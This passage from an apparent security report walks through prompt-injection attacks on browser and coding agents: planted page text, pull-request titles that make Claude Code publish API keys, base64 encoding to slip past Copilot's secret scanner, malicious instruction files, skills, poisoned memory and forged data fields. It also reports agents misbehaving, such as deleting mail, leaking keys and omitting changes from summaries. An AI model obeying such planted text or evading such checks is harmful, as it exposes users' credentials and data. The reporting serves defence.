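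Requiring approval before purchases protects the user's money, but it would not have stopped the Reddit attack, in which the agent bought nothing. Requiring approval before logging in or posting could have stopped it, provided the user realised that a summary requires neither. In Anthropic's own early testing, Claude deleted a user's mail without confirmation after an email posing as a request from the employer's security team asked for messages to be deleted. Purchase approval would not have stopped that attack either, though Anthropic says its later defences do. If only a short list of sensitive actions requires approval, an attacker can look for a harmful action that isn't on it.

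A confirmation prompt also has to reach the user and describe the action correctly. LayerX got past Claude's early confirmations by repeatedly sending a message of consent, which worked because the extension did not tie an approval to a particular action or check who gave it. The researchers also changed the label on a "Share" button to "Request feedback" so that Claude would think clicking it was harmless. Anthropic's May release put approvals in the side panel, where a script on the page cannot press the button. LayerX also recommends making each approval valid only once, for one specific action.

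Approval requests interrupt the user, who may stop reading them after seeing dozens. Willison doubts that end users can reasonably make good decisions about these risks at all. Anthropic has since moved away from constant approval. Its *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a setting, now the default in the new side panel, in which software reviews most actions and Claude stops for the user mainly before irreversible or costly ones, such as purchases. If the forged click still worked in that version, it would in most cases face a software check instead of an approval box.

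### Logged-out browsing

An attacker can steal much less through an agent that is not logged in to anything. In the Reddit demonstration, such an agent would have stopped at Gmail's login page. Brave wants browsers to keep agent browsing apart from regular browsing, so that users don't enter the riskier mode by accident. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts such as banking or healthcare. Chrome installs extensions separately in each profile, so a separate profile would also keep out a malicious extension that the user had added to the main one.

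A hostile page can still distort a summary or get the agent to show a phishing link when the user is logged out. Logged-out browsing also removes much of the reason to have a browser agent. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, Anthropic promotes the extension as a way to work in internal dashboards and vendor portals with the user's existing logins, but on its help page it strongly advises against using the extension for work accounts with sensitive company data. A customer who follows that advice closely gives up many of the uses in the announcement.

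As a compromise, users can log the agent's profile in to only the accounts a task needs. Companies can restrict Claude to a list of approved sites, which protects other sites but makes open-ended research difficult. Anthropic blocked financial sites during the pilot, but Claude now asks for permission before opening them.

### Classifiers that screen pages and actions

Anthropic uses one type of classifier to scan what Claude reads, as Microsoft's XPIA filter does for Copilot. Another type compares Claude's next action with the user's request. Perplexity later built BrowseSafe to detect hostile instructions in web pages. The Decoder reports that Perplexity described browser agents' access to logged-in services as an "unexplored attack surface".

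Screening pages can stop an attack before the agent does anything, but only if the classifier recognises it. The faint text in the screenshot and the encoded mail data both show that changing the form of content can get it past a check designed for another form. Checking the agent's actions can work even when the hidden text goes undetected. Reading a login code in Gmail and posting it on Reddit plainly doesn't fit a request to summarise a page, so a good action check would have blocked the Comet attack however the attacker had worded it.

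The forged click is harder for both types to catch. It loads a prompt that Anthropic wrote, and the task appears to come from the user, so the page contains no hostile instruction and Claude's actions match the apparent request. Manifold proposed a conventional remedy, which is for the extension to reject script-generated clicks.

In Anthropic's August tests, almost no injections succeeded with both types of classifier running, though the company warns on its help page that new attacks may succeed. The classifiers also cause false alarms and reduce users' privacy somewhat, because the check on Claude's actions can include the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy.

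### What the two companies had published

Perplexity knew about this type of attack early, having hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the assistant before Comet's launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. Commissioning the audit was good practice, but the public account of it appeared in February 2026, almost seven months after Brave's report. On 22 October 2025, the day after Brave disclosed the screenshot attack, Perplexity's security team published a post on its defences that acknowledged prompt injection remained unsolved. PPC Land notes that the company did not publicly list which vulnerabilities it had fixed and which design problems remained. People who tried Comet in its first months therefore learned about the danger mainly from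 outside researchers.

Anthropic had published far more by the time LayerX and Manifold reported the flaws they had found. Its pilot announcement gave attack success rates with and without safeguards, described the deleted emails and advised against using the extension on financial, legal or medical sites. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* alongside a wider release. *Mitigating the risk* explained why browsers increase the risk and called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". Willison judged the pilot the most open-eyed approach he had seen, though he thought it would fail.

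All of this concerned hostile content that misleads the model. Neither post discussed whether another extension could give Claude orders. The forged click worked whichever Claude model the user had selected, so the published success rates did not apply to it. As of 14 July 2026, The Hacker News found no CVE and no advisory from Anthropic for either of Manifold's findings. It advised users to turn off "Act without asking" and to review every extension with access to claude.ai. Anthropic's help page lists many precautions against hidden instructions, but the list does not include checking other extensions.

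## Coding agents: the GitHub comments that extracted secrets from three products

The attack on Comet began when a user asked for a summary, but many coding agents need no request because their owners have set them to run whenever someone proposes a change to a program or reports a fault in it. In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that an outsider could use such a proposal or report to extract secret keys from Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University worked with him after he found the flaw in Anthropic's product.

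Guan named the method "Comment and Control" in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026). The name is a pun on "command and control", the security term for the channel an attacker uses to direct hijacked machines. In this attack the channel was GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a server.

### Strangers' text and secret keys on the same machine

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Each project has a repository, which holds the code and its history. People propose changes to the code by opening a pull request, which contains the changes, a title and a description. They report faults by opening an issue, which is a discussion thread. On a public project, almost anybody with an account can do either.

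GitHub Actions is GitHub's automation service. A project's maintainers write a workflow, a file that lists jobs and the events that start them, such as a new pull request or comment. When one of those events occurs, GitHub runs the jobs on a temporary computer called a runner. Programmers have long used workflows to test and publish software, and a job can also run an AI agent.

Many of these jobs need keys to other services. A job that publishes a program needs a key to the site where users download it. An agent needs a key to the service that runs its model, and a GitHub token to post its comments. Maintainers store such keys as GitHub "secrets", and workflows commonly pass them to a job as environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Other programs that the job starts usually inherit a copy.

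This arrangement is tolerable for an ordinary test program, which does only what its code specifies. But an agent with a command line can run whatever its prompt leads it to run, and on GitHub the prompt includes text from strangers. According to Guan, the root problem is that the agent needs both the secrets and the untrusted text to do its job.

### From a pull request's title to a published key

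Claude Code Security Review is a ready-made job that looks for vulnerabilities in proposed code and posts its findings as comments on the pull request. Its software pasted the pull request's title directly into Claude's prompt. It also placed no restriction on Claude's tools and let Claude inherit every environment variable. The attack followed from these choices:

1. The attacker opens a pull request with instructions to Claude in the title.
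2. The workflow starts automatically, and the title enters the prompt.
3. Claude runs a command that lists the programs on the runner together with their environment variables, which include the Anthropic key and the GitHub token.
4. Claude puts the output in its report as a "security finding", and the job posts the report on the pull request.
5. The attacker reads the keys there.

Claude fetched the keys itself while it was running. OpenAI's advice to keep credentials out of the text sent to the model is sound, but it would not have prevented this theft because the keys were not in the starting prompt.

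The output also appeared in the job's log, which few people read. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), the attacker could then rename the pull request to something like "fix typo", close it and delete the bot's message, so a maintainer who looked later might notice nothing.

A stolen Anthropic key lets the thief use Claude at the owner's expense. The GitHub token's permissions depend on the workflow. The example workflow in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, the action's documentation page, uses a token that lets its holder comment on pull requests and read the code but not change it. Projects that give their agents broader tokens, or keep publishing keys in the same job, risk greater damage.

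### Gemini's fake trusted section

Google's product brings Gemini into GitHub issue discussions. Its prompt contains the issue's title, body and comments in a section for additional content. The researchers opened an issue with hostile instructions in the title, then escalated them in comments. In one comment, they imitated a section of trusted content and told Gemini that it could share keys because the environment was safe. Gemini then posted its own API key in a public comment.

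The fake section worked even though it was inside the part of the prompt meant for outside content. This fits the experiments of Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, in which the style of a passage mattered more than the label marking its source.

### Copilot's three extra safeguards

GitHub's Copilot agent is a separate product from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant in the EchoLeak case. A maintainer assigns the GitHub agent an issue, and it writes code in the background and opens a pull request. Anthropic's and Google's products relied on the model's training and instructions to resist injection, but GitHub had added three safeguards outside the model. Guan got past all three.

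He first had to get a maintainer to assign the issue, so he wrote a harmless-looking request for debugging help and put the real instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display. The maintainer saw only the request, but Copilot also received the hidden instructions.

The first safeguard removed sensitive environment variables only from the command line that Copilot uses. Copilot's main program and the tool server running beside it kept their own copies, which a command that lists running programs could read. The second safeguard was a scanner that checks Copilot's changes for secrets before they leave the machine. It looks for the first letters of GitHub's tokens, so Guan had Copilot encode the output in base64, a common way of rewriting data as plain letters and digits. The third was a firewall that blocks connections to unapproved sites, but GitHub was approved because Copilot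 has to send its work there.

Copilot saved the encoded data in a file with an innocuous name and included it in the pull request. Guan downloaded the file, decoded it and found four credentials from the tool server's environment. The Microsoft 365 attacks had similarly used Bing and Teams to get data past the list of approved domains.

| Product | What starts the agent | Where the attacker writes | Safeguards outside the model | Where the keys appear |
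|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A new pull request | Its title, in plain view | None reported | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log |
| Gemini CLI Action | A new issue or comment | The issue's title and comments, in plain view | None reported | A public comment on the issue |
| Copilot agent | A maintainer assigning an issue | Hidden text in the issue | Filtered variables, secret scanning, firewall | A file in Copilot's pull request |

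Guan stresses that the first two attacks need no action by the victim, whereas ordinary indirect injection works only when someone asks the agent about the hostile content. This also makes the attacks easy to repeat, since an attacker can open another pull request whenever an attempt fails.

### What the companies did

Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025, at first demonstrating it with a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether he could extract keys, and he showed that he could. In November, Anthropic paid him and slightly raised the flaw's severity score. GitHub initially closed the Copilot report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then extracted the filter from Copilot's code to prove that GitHub had meant to prevent such thefts. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026.

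| Company | Severity score | Bounty | Technical change | Change to documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.4 out of 10 (critical), up from 9.3 | $100 | Blocked one command | Security warning on the action's page |
| Google | None reported | $1,337 | Extra warnings in Gemini's instructions | None reported |
| GitHub | None reported | $500 | None confirmed | None reported |

None of these changes removed the cause. Anthropic blocked the command that Guan had used to list programs, but the same information is available by other means. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that the attack still worked in principle, although he had not attempted a full bypass of the repaired version. He recommends allowing only the few tools a reviewer needs, rather than blocking individual commands. Google added warnings telling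 the model to be more careful but did not change its tools.

VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* (2026) reports that all three companies patched the flaw, but GitHub's reply to Guan doesn't support that. GitHub called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said the company was exploring ways to restrict it further. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points to GitHub's March 2026 roadmap, which lists more narrowly scoped secrets and an outbound firewall for Actions as planned measures.

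When the findings became public in April, none of the companies had issued a CVE or a security advisory, and none answered Lyons's questions. This silence mattered more in practice than the brevity of Microsoft's notice about EchoLeak, because Microsoft had fixed Copilot for everyone on its own servers. Claude Code Security Review runs in each customer's workflow, and the customer chooses the version. Anthropic's example workflow always fetches the latest version, so projects that copied it got the fix automatically. Other projects pin a specific version, a common precaution against unwanted changes by a supplier, and keep the flaw until they update. An advisory is the usual way to reach these users, and Guan said he knew of some.

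The CVE system can evidently accommodate this kind of flaw, although VentureBeat suggests it has not caught up. Microsoft had already obtained a CVE number for EchoLeak, which was also a prompt injection. In August 2026, researchers at the Black Hat security conference showed that a single malicious GitHub issue could compromise coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic released several patches and this time assigned a number, CVE-2026-54316, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. A later section discusses whether companies should routinely announce such repairs, along with other explanations for gaps in disclosure.

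### Where the "not hardened" warning appears

Several accounts of the Comment and Control attack claim that Anthropic had predicted it in a system card. VentureBeat attributes the words "not hardened against prompt injection" to the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Tsiklauri, a security architect, attributes them to a system card for Claude Code in the blog post *Comment and Control* (2026), and urges readers to treat system cards as advance notice of flaws.

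In the action's own documentation, under "Security Considerations", Anthropic states that the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and tells users to run it only on pull requests they trust. It also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval before workflows run on outside contributors' pull requests. Guan quotes Anthropic as saying, in response to his report, that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

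Whether the *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) also contains the phrase is unconfirmed. VentureBeat gives no page number, and Tsiklauri calls the wording a paraphrase despite putting it in quotation marks. Even if it does, the phrase was not a prediction, because Anthropic published the card on 16 April, a day after Guan's disclosure and about six months after his private report. By Lyons's account, the warning in the documentation dates from November 2025, so it also followed the report. But it preceded the public disclosure by about five months, and anyone who installed the action during that time could have read it.

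The warning's location matters because the two documents reach different people. A maintainer who installs the action copies the example workflow from its documentation page, and the warning is directly below that example, along with the setting to change. The Opus 4.7 card is 231 pages long and describes a model that customers use in many products, so a maintainer has little reason to open it before adding a code reviewer. A maintainer who did look for a card might well have picked a different one, because the documentation lists the older Opus 4.1 as the action's default model.

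A system card can give false comfort here. VentureBeat reports that in tests for the February 2026 Opus 4.6 card, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards. That result for a model in a test setting doesn't cover a product that pastes a title written by a stranger into its instructions and gives the model an unrestricted command line. A maintainer deciding whether to install the action would learn more from the one-sentence warning than from the score.

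Neither document alerts someone who installed the action earlier and has had no reason to reread its page.

### Was the action meant only for trusted contributions?

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's position is that the action handles trusted contributions from a project's own members by default. Users who open it to outsiders accept additional risk and must restrict the agent's permissions themselves.

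GitHub's default rules support this position. A stranger normally cannot add code to a repository directly, and so proposes changes from a fork, a copy under the stranger's own account. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows started by a pull request from a fork. Anthropic's example workflow uses the ordinary pull-request trigger, to which this rule applies. In a project that copied the example unchanged, a workflow started by a stranger's pull request should therefore have no Anthropic key to leak, and Claude could not run without one.

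To steal the key from such a project, an attacker would need the right to add code to the repository. Strangers could also steal it if the project used a different trigger that supplies secrets to outsiders' pull requests. Guan acknowledges this limit and says that some projects use this trigger, but does not estimate how many. VentureBeat claims that most agent integrations need the riskier trigger, though Anthropic's own example does not use it. The rule on forks does not protect a workflow that reacts to issues, as Gemini's does.

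Anthropic's launch announcement, *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, is harder to reconcile with its position. It presented the action as a way of "automatically analyzing every pull request when it's opened" and ensuring that no code reached production without a basic security review. It did not mention limiting the action to trusted contributors. Anthropic also rated the flaw's severity close to the maximum, which would be odd if the flaw affected only people who misused the product.

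Users would also have struggled to restrict the agent as Anthropic expects. The documentation lists nine settings for the action, including the model, the time limit and the folders to skip, but none that limits Claude's tools. A maintainer can narrow the GitHub token's permissions in the workflow file, but this doesn't stop Claude from reading the Anthropic key. Users also couldn't rely on Claude Code's main safeguard, explicit approval of sensitive operations. Anthropic's general security page for Claude Code lists it among the protections against injection, but nobody is there to approve anything when a job runs unattended on a GitHub runner.

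The recommended approval setting would help against the demonstrated attack, because the hostile text was in the title, where a maintainer could see it. But it also requires a person to inspect a stranger's contribution before the automatic review can run, which removes much of the benefit of automatic review for a busy public project.

The position fairly describes how people should use the action now. It doesn't excuse the original design, because even a reviewer of trusted code didn't need an unrestricted command line. Following Guan's advice to grant only the tools the task requires would have done the product little harm.

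A trusted contributor can also submit untrusted text, because programmers routinely add or update outside libraries, which are packages of code written by people they have never met. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that works when a user asks them to check such a library for security problems. The research institute spread its injections through the library's source code and did not use the special instruction files that coding agents load from a project folder. It got the agents to run its code on the user's machine, in modes where the software approves actions without asking the user each time. The affected models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both newer than the models available when Guan made his first report. The institute attacked the command-line programs and did not test Anthropic's GitHub action, but the action reads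 the same kind of material.

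## Instruction files, add-ons and memory: text that an agent trusts by design

Developers often put a file called AGENTS.md in a project folder to tell coding agents which tools to use, how to run the tests and what style to follow. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. An agent loads the file when a session starts and is supposed to follow it, so an attacker who can write one can instruct the agent directly, without having to trick it into treating an email or a pull request title as the user's instructions. Attackers can use skills, tool descriptions and stored memory in a similar way, because agents treat them as guidance or fact.

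### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, the security firm Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. Somebody had written the file for OpenAI's Codex and disguised it as ordinary engineering guidelines, but nobody knew how it had got into the folder.

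The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, suspect a website as the source of the malicious instruction file. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains that a web page can start a download without a click, and that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save downloads to one folder without asking where each file should go. On Forever's test page, the file downloaded as soon as the visitor left, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Operating systems ask for approval before they run a program from the internet, but this protection doesn't cover plain text files.

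Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and it treats Downloads as trusted after the user has worked there. Whatever task the researchers gave Codex in that folder, it first added a tool server called "project tools" to its own settings and then installed the package. These settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, runs the attacker's command. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not undo the change.

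Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. They attribute the high rate partly to the file's length (13 KB) and dull tone, since Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Neither Help Net Security nor Mynavi News gives the model versions or the number of attempts, so it is hard to tell whether the figure applies to other versions of Codex.

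The researchers then wrote their own CLAUDE.md to test Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. The file asked the agent to save a small settings change, which it presented as the company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests to a server that the researchers controlled instead of to Anthropic. Each request carries the user's login token, which the researchers could capture and replay to act as the user. The next time Claude Code started in the folder, their server could also pose as the model and send back commands for the agent to run.

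This attack worked about 50 percent of the time, but accounts differ on what that figure measures. Help Net Security applies it to the settings change and adds that the researchers ran code within the same session in about a fifth of tests. Clubic applies it to the complete attack chain. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* attributes the token theft to the customer's file, but the theft was part of the researchers' own experiment.

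About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally, and about a quarter of agent sessions open a browser. An agent could therefore visit the page that downloads the file and later follow the file's instructions. Forever sells software that monitors agents, and its customers may not be typical users, but its main advice is free to follow. It recommends not starting an agent in Downloads and reading any instruction file you didn't write before an agent does.

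### Were the agents working as designed?

Weizman and Samet argue that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch". They say an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended, much as a browser is when it displays a phishing page. A coding agent that ignored project instructions would be much less useful, and a malicious AGENTS.md has the same format as a legitimate one.

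Developers have used similar reasoning to decline reports. NVIDIA's security testers built a malicious code library that checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file made Codex add a five-minute delay to the user's program and omit the change from its summary. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, OpenAI replied that this did not significantly raise the risk. That is a reasonable argument, because someone whose library is already running on the machine can do harm without Codex. But it doesn't apply to the Downloads attack, which starts with only a text file.

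Forever reported another flaw, which let a web page inside a project folder read the rest of the disk through the browser built into Claude Desktop or VS Code. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports, and both pointed to the prompt that asks developers whether they trust a folder. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Weizman said that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic seems to have applied its position inconsistently. It declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted one that another firm, Noma Security, filed the next day.

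The "working as designed" argument explains why an agent reads the file, but not why the file should be able to change the agent's settings for every other project or where the agent sends a login token. Anthropic has treated comparable behaviour as a flaw before. The security firm Check Point found that a setting hidden in a project folder could run an attacker's command as soon as Claude Code opened the project, and that another flaw could route a session through an attacker's server. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that these flaws have since been fixed. The result for the user is much the same as in Forever's test, although there the attack depended on getting the model to write the setting, whereas in the Check Point cases the harness acted on a settings file without waiting for the user.

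OpenAI could therefore probably reduce the risk of the Downloads attack, for example by making Codex ask before it adds a tool server and identify the server by name. Users may click through that question too, but adding a server is rarer and more specific than opening a folder. The AGENTS.md specification itself has no security model and does not separate documentation from privileged instructions, according to Prompt Security, a vendor.

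### Skills and tool descriptions

A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which tells an agent how to do a particular task. The folder may also contain scripts for the agent to run. According to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*, Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025. A user who installs a stranger's skill is asking the agent to follow that stranger's instructions.

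Users of OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. By January 2026, it contained hundreds of malicious skills. Levi analysed an attack that used one of them in February and found the hostile instructions in the skill's documentation. No harmful code ran until the agent acted on that text. One command then removed the tag that macOS puts on downloaded files, so the attacker's program ran without a permission prompt. The program copied files to the attacker's server and could wipe the originals.

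Counts of malicious skills vary widely. According to gentic.news, the security firm Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign. Snyk, another security firm, scanned 3,984 and found critical security issues in 534, but human reviewers confirmed only 76 as malicious. Antiy CERT later counted 1,184 poisoned skills, according to Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier*.

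Malicious skills are hard to identify, partly because legitimate ones can look similar. Firmis Labs (2026) found that its scanner flagged security tools unusually often, because a program that checks a computer's keys and network ports does many of the same things as one that steals data. Snyk's 76 is the most conservative of these figures, though reviewers can also miss malicious skills.

Tool servers create a related risk because the first prompt contains a description of every available tool, written by the tool's publisher. In tool poisoning, the publisher hides instructions in that description. The user seldom sees the text, but the model reads it before calling any tool, so a malicious description can also affect how the agent uses other, legitimate tools. Researchers at Invariant Labs showed that one malicious server could extract a user's entire WhatsApp history this way, according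 to Own Your AI's *How to Vet AI Agent Plugins & Skills* (2026).

A company can at least log what its agents send to a tool server and what the server returns. In Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, Noma argues that skills are harder to monitor because they go straight into the model's prompt and their effect depends on the rest of the conversation.

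Ox Security, which like Forever sells security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They included npm and Python packages, tool servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports these results for the components that Ox flagged as suspicious:

| Among flagged components | Tool servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
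| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |
| Instructions to send data out | Not reported | 44% |

These percentages are shares of the components Ox flagged, not of all tool servers or skills. If Ox had flagged one server in a hundred, for example, 22 percent of the flagged servers would be about one in 450 of all servers. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many components Ox flagged. The security vendor Island found signs of manipulation in about 3.3 percent of the tool-server builds it examined, which gives a rough idea of the base rate, but it used different criteria and a different sample.

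The contrast between the first two rows is more useful. None of the flagged skills ran code on installation, so a scanner that looks only for that behaviour would have missed them all. Ox also found that 67 percent of servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where customers cannot inspect the code, and that 82 percent were malicious in the first version it saw. Comparing versions would catch a harmless tool that later became malicious, a risk Microsoft warned developers about in 2025, but not a tool that was malicious from the start.

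### Stored memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferred meeting times or the address of a supplier. The harness saves the notes and adds them to later prompts. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the agent to save a false or hostile note.

Suppose the inbox assistant reads an attacker's email claiming that the accounts department has a new address, and saves this as a fact. Three weeks later the user asks it to send an invoice to accounts, and it sends the invoice to the attacker. By then the email is no longer in the prompt, so a filter that scans the day's messages finds nothing. A check that compares the action with the request may also miss the attack, because the user did ask the assistant to send the invoice. The harness could reduce the risk by recording where each note came from and asking the user before saving anything from an outsider.

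Van hamme and colleagues include long-term memory among the parts of an agent that an attacker can use to influence later sessions. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory as one of four kinds of attack that research teams demonstrated within about ten days in July 2026. There is little evidence from real use. Firmis Labs reports memory-poisoning patterns in 637 skills, but it uses the term for attempts to alter other agents' standing instructions or tool definitions, and its scanner had trouble distinguishing security tools from attacks.

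A case from Check Point suggests how much influence persistent text can have, although the attacker was the user. Claude Code refused when an operator who broke into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies first asked it for help. He then put instructions for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test a system's security) in a CLAUDE.md file. According to ETN, the agent adopted them in every later session and ran 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

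### Agent data injection

The accounts email contains no order to the agent and works because the agent accepts its contents as true. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) study a version of this attack in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, where the attacker's text imitates data that the agent has good reason to trust.

The paper divides the data an agent receives into two parts. Trusted data comes from the tool itself, such as the sender's address that a mail server attaches to a message. Untrusted data is whatever an outsider can write, such as the message's body. In ordinary prompt injection, the model treats the attacker's text almost as if it were part of its instructions, while in agent data injection it treats the text almost as if it were trusted data. The agent then continues with the user's task, but relies on false information.

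Tools usually return data in a format such as JSON, which uses punctuation to mark where each field begins and ends. An attacker can write a message whose body imitates the start of a second message with a forged sender. A conventional program would still read this as one message, because the tool marks the attacker's punctuation as ordinary text. But a language model estimates the structure instead of applying exact rules, so it can read the forgery as a separate message. The forgery often worked even when the attacker replaced the quotation marks with dollar signs.

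Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on real products:

- **A false button.** Browser agents refer to each button on a page by a number. The attacker posts a product review that imitates a "Read More" button but carries the number of the "Buy Now" button. The agent tries to read more reviews and buys the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser.
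- **A false author.** A developer asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a GitHub issue. The attacker's comment imitates a second comment by the maintainer, and the agent runs the attacker's command. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.
- **A false history.** The description of a pull request imitates the record of a tool call that has already fetched the code and found it harmless. The same three coding agents then merged malicious code without looking at it.

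Approval prompts gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked for approval before clicking but did not identify the element. The coding agents showed the user a justification based on the forged data, so the request looked reasonable. The button attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which labels page elements with random codes that an attacker cannot predict.

The researchers also asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. The forgery succeeded in 31 to 43 percent of cases with JSON data, depending on the model. With web pages, the success rate ranged from 33 percent (Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) to 100 percent (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini).

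They then gave an agent running GPT-5.2 a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks and compared the two kinds of attack. Only 0.2 percent of 935 ordinary injections succeeded without any added defence, against 49.1 percent of 108 data injections. The added defences varied greatly:

| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model's own training | 49.1% |
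| Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then has separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without data tracking | Has a model with no tools read the untrusted text | 25.0% |
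| Progent | Restricts actions by fixed policies | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks where every value came from | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the 108 data injections because it looks for instructions, and a forged sender or button number is not an instruction. AlignmentCheck, which checks the agent's actions, passed 94 of the 108 and identified the real cause in only one of the 14 it flagged. This type of check would have stopped the Comet attack, because posting a login code on Reddit has nothing to do with summarising a page. But it can miss a data injection when the action, such as clicking "Read More" or applying a maintainer's fix, matches what the user wanted.

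Strict data tracking stopped every attack but cut the share of normal tasks the agent completed from 86.5 percent to 36.5 percent. Random field names are simple to add, and with them the agent still completed 83.3 percent. They fail when the attacker adds a false item to a list that the agent processes as a whole, such as an extra payment when it adds up payments.

The comparison is limited because the 935 ordinary injections came from an existing collection, and an attacker who adapts would probably succeed more than 0.2 percent of the time. The agent experiment also used only one model, from 2025. Still, the gap is large enough to affect how to interpret the low attack rates in system cards. If the tests contained only hostile instructions, those rates are little evidence that a model resists false data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

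### Attacks in practice

Agent data injection, NVIDIA's attack on Codex and Forever's attack on Claude Code are laboratory demonstrations. The customer's AGENTS.md file and the ClawHub skills were real cases. Criminals have used project files against coding agents in other campaigns.

The largest such attack appears to be Miasma, a worm. According to Falcon Internet, it has been spreading since 1 June 2026, and Microsoft, Snyk and Wiz are among the organisations tracking it. Vaughan (2026) explains that the worm adds configuration for 15 coding tools to the repositories it infects. When a developer opens an infected project, the configuration starts a script that collects credentials, and the worm uses stolen GitHub tokens to copy itself into more repositories. For 13 of the tools, it installs a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment. These hooks work without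 deceiving the model, so training it to resist prompt injection would not stop them. For Cursor, the worm relies on prompt injection.

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes files that people uploaded to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. One was a settings file in a fake coding challenge that led developers to download and run an attacker's code when they opened the project. The attack closely resembled campaigns that analysts often attribute to North Korea. Another was a skill with instructions for the agent to send API keys to an outside server as "maintenance" without telling the user. No scanner had detected the skill in nearly two months.

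Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra also found two settings files that redirected Claude Code's traffic to outside servers, the technique Forever later tested. These files are weaker evidence of crime. The operator of one server sells its services for cryptocurrency, so some users may have installed the file themselves to get cheaper access to Claude. The researchers report no confirmed theft through either file.

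At least one theft seems to have succeeded. FixVibeCode's *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It* describes an incident that the security firm Field Effect detected on 23 April. A repository's configuration led a coding agent in Cursor to download and run AMOS Stealer, a password-stealing program, and credentials left the machine in under two minutes. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into content that agents read.

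An experiment on live company networks suggests that attackers could get AI agents to install malicious software by exploiting errors in website documentation. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for AI agents. Researchers checked 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors, and found 120 whose files pointed to software packages or domains that nobody had registered. They registered some of these names and put up harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. The websites' owners had meant no harm, but their documentation was out of date or mistaken, and the agents trusted it.

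## Too much access: damage done with permissions the agent already had

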